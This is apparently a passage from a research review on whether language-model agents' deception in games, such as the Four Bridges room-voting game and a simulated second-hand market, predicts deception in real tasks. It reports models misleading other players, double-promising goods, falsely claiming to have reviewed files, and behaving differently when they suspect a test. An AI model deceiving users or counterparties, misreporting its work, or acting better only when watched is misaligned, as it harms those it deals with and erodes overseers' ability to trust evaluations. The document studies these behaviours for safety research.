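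Some results change less when the game is reworded. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues rewrote their public goods game as a community project, and Llama 3.3 70B still contributed nearly all its tokens. They say the rewording did not significantly change the core behavior of either model they tested. However, o1-mini's rate of free-riding fell from 69 to 46 percent, and they ran the new version only once, so the drop could be chance or a real effect.

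### What a fair comparison would hold constant

The simplest fair way to test whether agents do better when they can talk is to run the same game with and without messages, keeping the model, memory, tools and reasoning limit the same. Extra text alone can change how some models play, so a third version could replace the messages with irrelevant text of the same length.

The payoffs should also be identical, including any reward for finishing first. In the *MINDGAMES* prisoner's dilemma, as in *Skill Issue*, only the player with the highest total won, so comparing it with an ordinary silent prisoner's dilemma would mix the effect of chat with the effect of that reward.

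The choice of opponents also needs care. If an agent plays copies of itself, allowing messages changes both sides, and a higher score may only mean that its opponents have become easier to exploit. Fixed opponents would make the agent's own contribution clearer, provided those opponents can respond sensibly to messages. A second set of games between copies could then show how whole groups behave.

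Researchers should report each agent's own payoff separately from the group's total. They could also compare the agent's payoff with the most it could have earned against the same opponents. Readers would then be able to see when an agent gave up points to help others, instead of seeing the same behavior scored as a failure in one game and a success in another.

Finally, the program should handle errors the same way in every version and record them. The benchmark design in *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) marks an answer as invalid if the program can't identify a single move in it, which is much safer than substituting a move. It also calls for several wordings of each game, including neutral, cooperative and competitive stories. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) also tests the format of the game's history, comparing tables with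 narrative text.

No study described here meets all these conditions. The closest are the experiments that add messages to an otherwise similar game. Their results range from almost no change in bargaining efficiency to a rise in cooperation from 0 to 97 percent in a stag hunt. Because the effects vary so much, an average across all games of communication would not help much in predicting how an agent will do in any one of them.

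## What deception in games says about deception elsewhere

A language model that lies well in Werewolf might also lie to a customer, a supplier or the person it works for. It might equally be honest with all of them, since lying is simply how one plays Werewolf. An argument from deception in games to risk outside them needs five premises:

1. The model misleads another player.
2. It does so because misleading serves its aim, and not by mistake.
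3. It is not merely playing a part that someone gave it.
4. The pattern survives changes of wording, opponent and model version.
5. Real tasks offer similar incentives and opportunities to mislead.

### Whether the model misleads anyone

*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) describes a game that makes a good test case because no player is assigned to deceive. Four agents talk, then vote for rooms. Three of the four rooms have food, and one is a "death room". An agent alone in a food room scores 2, two who share one score 1 each, and three or more score 0. Anyone in the death room loses 1. One agent knows which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone does.

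If the informed agent keeps quiet and the four spread out, it can score 2 while someone else loses 1. If it warns everyone, four agents have to fit into three food rooms, so at best two are alone and two share. If chance decides who shares, each agent's expected score is 1.5. Honesty would raise the group's total from 5 to 6 but lower the informed agent's score by half a point on average.

Eight models each played the informed agent 49 times. Casey and colleagues classified 73 percent of the runs as deceptive, with rates from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Opus 5 clearly tried to mislead, proposing the death room to another agent in 90 percent of its runs. Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that sent someone else there. Silence leaves the other players ignorant, but it doesn't by itself give them a false belief.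 The 73 percent therefore includes unhelpful as well as misleading conduct. Lying was far rarer, and only one of the 392 runs was placed in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

### Whether misleading serves the model's aim

An agent that sends a rival to the death room may have done so on purpose or because it confused the rooms. Moves and messages alone rarely settle which, but experimenters can change the incentives and see whether the behavior changes too. In a second version of the game, Casey and colleagues told all four agents that one of them knew the death room, without identifying that agent. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, including from 90 percent to zero in GPT-5.6 Sol. A model that had only confused the rooms would not be expected to improve. But the agents may also have read the added sentence as a hint to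 share the information, so the change in incentives isn't the only possible cause.

Where deception continued, it became more blatant. The number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and 28 of the 42 were Grok's. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when asked.

Other false statements serve no visible aim, such as the Llama agents' reversed announcements in the El Farol game, which earned them almost nothing.

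An agent's private plans come closer to showing purpose, because the agent writes them before it speaks. But a plan is also text written in response to a prompt, so Shi and colleagues call what it shows self-reported premeditation.

Similarly, a reasoning trace that mentions no motive is poor evidence that there was none. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained coding models to add type hints (notes on what kind of data the code handles) more often when a prompt looked like a test. They then resampled the main model's reasoning until it contained no detectable mention of testing. The model still added type hints 7 points more often in test-like prompts, and a smaller model treated the same way did so 65 points more often. Because they trained this habit into the models, the experiment doesn't show how often such hidden habits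 arise by themselves.

Researchers could use a model's internal activations to detect what it leaves out of its text, but only if they know what they are detecting. The classifier that separated deliberate defections from accidental ones in the prisoner's dilemma may only have detected the word the model was about to write. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) has a better design. It tests whether activations from before the decision predict the choice, using 750 honest and 750 deceptive records of agents that run into a limitation and must either report it or carry on.

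Researchers can also alter a model's activations. Casey and colleagues put Qwen3.6-27B in the informed role, where it deceived in 86 percent of runs. When they added an activation pattern associated with honesty, deception fell to zero at the highest strength. The pattern can therefore control the behavior, but it may not represent honesty, since a general push to volunteer information could have the same effect.

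### Whether the model is playing a part

The role-play objection is strongest in hidden-role games such as Werewolf. *AgentDecept* (2026) contrasts social games with routine tasks that a user delegates to an agent, relying on the agent's report. For that user, deception is "a breach of trust, not a move in a game". Fiction adds to the problem because a model may continue the story in character. Gemini perhaps did this in the nuclear crisis, where its "bravado" echoed its instructions.

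*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) rates a deception method built for hidden-role games as a minimal risk, partly because the method needs a fixed set of moves and the effects of one round don't carry over to the next. That is reasonable for a program that can only make those moves, but much less reassuring for a language model, because it talks to other players in the same language it would use with customers.

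Four Bridges avoids part of the objection by assigning no deceptive role. But the prompt gives every agent the goal of scoring as high as possible, and it describes the informed agent's knowledge as secret, which a model could take as an instruction not to share it. Casey and colleagues accept that dishonesty is a rational strategy in their game, and that a model may worry less about the consequences there than in deployment. When they told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5 changed much, from 100 to 76 percent. The other models may not have taken the deaths seriously, or may have given little weight to harming others. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, which have very different implications for safety.

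Even if role-play fully explained the deception in games, the risk would remain, because people assign roles in deployment too. A company may tell an agent to be a ruthless seller. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* cites earlier research in which delegating to AI increased dishonest behavior. A model that deceives whenever its role seems to call for it puts the people it deals with at risk, whether or not it has any inclination of its own to deceive.

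### Whether the pattern survives a change of conditions

Some results are fairly stable when the group size or prompt changes. In the one-shot promise games, Shi and colleagues found that the average rate of broken announcements differed by only about one percentage point between groups of three and groups of five. Individual models' rates changed more, with DeepSeek-v3.2's rising by 8 points and Qwen3-30B's falling by 7. Claude Haiku 4.5's bluffing also remained stable when the prompt changed, although GPT-4o-mini's did not.

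Wording is a more serious problem. In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) wrote many versions of seven economic tasks, keeping each task's payoffs the same. They fitted a statistical model to predict a language model's choices from the payoffs in some versions, then tested it on a version left out of the fitting. For comparison, they fitted the same kind of statistical model directly to that version. If the language model responded only to payoffs, the two should predict its choices equally well, but the one fitted to other versions often did worse. DeepSeek-R1 was more consistent than the other four language models, most of which were small. The tasks didn't measure lying, but if a profile of a model's behavior fails when the same game is reworded, there is little reason to expect it to hold in a procurement task, where the payoffs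 differ too.

A model's score can also depend heavily on its opponent. *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B on three hidden-role games by rewarding it for winning. Over six games, its win rate on the hidden side rose from 51.9 to 74.4 percent against Gemma 3 27B, its opponent in training. Against Qwen3.8-27B, which it had not trained against, the rate was 37.5 percent both before and after training. These results are evidence about the model's skill at deception rather than its willingness to deceive.

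Results for one model are a poor guide to how related models will behave. In Four Bridges, GPT-5.6 Sol deceived in 90 percent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Terra did so in 6 percent. In Affonso's comparison, cooperation rates shifted just as unpredictably between model generations.

### Whether real tasks offer similar incentives

*BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulates a second-hand market in which agents trade on behalf of users. Three markets, each with 100 agents, ran for 30 simulated days. Then, in separate runs, each of five models under test took over 20 of the agents in each market for another week. The ordinary prompt included instructions to list only items the agent owned and to describe their condition truthfully.

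Under this prompt, the agents tried to overstate an item's condition only nine times. But all five models tried to promise one item to several buyers, in a total of 71 cases. The platform didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer, so some of these cases could reflect poor bookkeeping. Carelessness is probably not the whole explanation, because in 52 cases the agents considered or planned a double promise in their recorded reasoning.

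Sales targets and deadlines raised the number of attempts to 107. Wang and colleagues attribute this to pressure, but the agents also made more deals, 1,921 instead of 1,457. Attempts per 100 deals rose only from 4.9 to 5.6, so most of the increase came from extra trading.

Instructions to exploit other traders had a much larger effect on some models. The table shows how many of the tested sellers' agreed deals went through even though the item was unavailable or the seller had overstated its condition.

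| Seller's model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

GPT-5.4's attempts to overstate condition rose from 2 to 677. It evidently could deceive buyers under the ordinary prompt but almost never tried to do so by overstating condition.

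How much agents gained from deceit depended on whether buyers inspected the goods. When agents were told to exploit others, average weekly earnings rose from $20 to $33 per agent, mostly through sales of items the sellers had never held. Wang and colleagues then recalculated earnings, assuming that buyers who inspected an item would refuse it if it was missing or worse than described. The gain almost disappeared, with average earnings of $17.65 under ordinary instructions and $18.18 under hostile ones. The incentive to deceive in Four Bridges may therefore exist in other markets that rely on sellers' word, but not in those with good inspection.

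Negotiation gives agents many opportunities to deceive, but they don't always use them. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet 4.6 seller with a minimum price of $1.29 that asked for $1.95 and called it a "fair price". But the paper also finds that agents don't exploit private information in the way game theory predicts.

Pressure increases deception outside markets too. *DecepEval* (2026) tested nine models on agent tasks, under neutral conditions and under conditions designed to induce deception. When induced, the models deceived in 87 percent of long tasks, 51 percent of tasks with tools and 37 percent of coding tasks, and the average increase over neutral conditions was about 42 percentage points. Coding may have had the lowest rate because its results are easy to check, which would fit the effect of inspection in the simulated market. Casey and colleagues cite research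 on other safety tests in 2026 that caught models deceiving outside games, for instance by claiming to have reviewed files they had skipped.

### Whether games predict behavior in real tasks

Finding deception in both games and realistic tasks doesn't establish that one predicts the other. Researchers would have to test the same models in both and check whether those that deceived most in games also deceived most in realistic tasks. No such study has come to light. Four Bridges and *BazaarBench* have no tested models in common, so even an informal comparison isn't possible. A proper test would also need a good number of models, because with only eight, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level.

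The closest evidence comes from a training study by He et al., who tested their game-trained model in assistant dialogues where it had a reason to hide bad news. Before reinforcement learning on the games, the model told outright falsehoods in 47 percent of dialogues and partial lies, such as evasions, in 27 percent. Afterward, outright falsehoods fell to 31 percent and partial lies rose to 45 percent, while the share of truthful answers, roughly a quarter, did not clearly change. Its behavior in the games shifted in a similar direction. It made fewer statements that contradicted the information it had, but more often accused players whom that information showed to be innocent.

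That result is some evidence that habits of deception can carry over from games to conversations with users. But it comes from one model with 4 billion parameters, and the training may simply have made its answers vaguer. A copy trained for just as long on games without hidden roles would help separate these explanations. The result also concerns the effects of training on games, so it doesn't show whether a game score predicts the behavior of a model without that training.

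Some methods for making models more honest carry over from other settings to games. The activation pattern that stopped Qwen3.6-27B from deceiving in Four Bridges came from scenarios in which a model reports on itself. A separate training method developed on such scenarios cut the model's deception in the game from 86 to 6 percent. So dishonesty in the game may share some internal basis with dishonesty elsewhere, at least in this model.

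*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that agents optimized only to win became more deceptive, and that their deceptive strategies carried over to new settings better than honest ones did. The new settings were also competitive, so the finding doesn't cover the ordinary case of an agent reporting to its own user.

### Models that suspect a test

Games could also understate the risk. If a model recognizes a test and behaves better because of it, researchers will see less deception than users will. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AI Security Institute tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 percent of the time but mentioned its suspicion in only 2.3 percent of interactions. Its predecessor's figures were 72 and 11 percent.

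*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a similar gap in six open-weight models. A classifier could use each model's activations to tell test prompts from ordinary chats better than chance, yet at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to test prompts showed no sign of awareness of being tested. The test prompts came from published benchmarks and the chats from real users, so the classifier may partly have detected a difference in style. Heidari and colleagues also note that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

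An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 provides causal evidence that suspicion of being tested can improve a model's behavior. Marius Hobbhahn describes it in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews other studies in which spontaneous mentions of a test were associated with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

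But suspicion doesn't always make a model more careful. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* points out that a model may comply more readily with a harmful request if it thinks nothing real is at stake. The effect also depends on what the model thinks is being tested. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* finds that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 points more often when it treated them in its reasoning as a test of its ability rather than of its boundaries.

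Casey and colleagues expect that a model aware of being tested would deceive less, which would make their deception rates conservative. But a model told to maximize its score could easily take Four Bridges for a test of skill and deceive more to do well. The evidence on test awareness comes mainly from safety tests and coding tasks, so it doesn't settle which effect is larger in a game. Researchers could find out by suppressing the features linked to suspicion while a model plays.

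### Can deceive, tends to deceive, will deceive

One well-documented case is enough to show that a model can deceive. GPT-6 Astra's sacrifice of a teammate in Blood on the Clocktower is such a case, because its private messages show that it planned the move. The case counts even if the model was role-playing, since an actor who lies convincingly on stage is still able to lie convincingly.

Researchers need repeated runs and a full description of the conditions to show that a model tends to deceive under them. Claude Opus 5 acted deceptively in all 49 of its Four Bridges runs, so its true rate under that prompt is very likely above 90 percent. The claim has to include the prompt because the same model's rate was 18 percent when the other players knew that someone was informed.

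How often a model will deceive in deployment also depends on how often the relevant conditions arise there. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol kept its Four Bridges rates in deployment, deceiving in 90 percent of tasks where nobody knows it has private information and in none where they do. If one task in ten were of the first kind, it would deceive in 9 percent of all tasks, and if nine in ten were, in 81 percent. We can't learn that proportion from a game, or whether the two rates would stay the same in deployment, where the stakes are real and the prompt is different. Anthropic applies much the same standard to its own safety tests, weighing a worrying transcript by whether a similar situation could plausibly occur in real use and whether the model would behave there as it did in the test.
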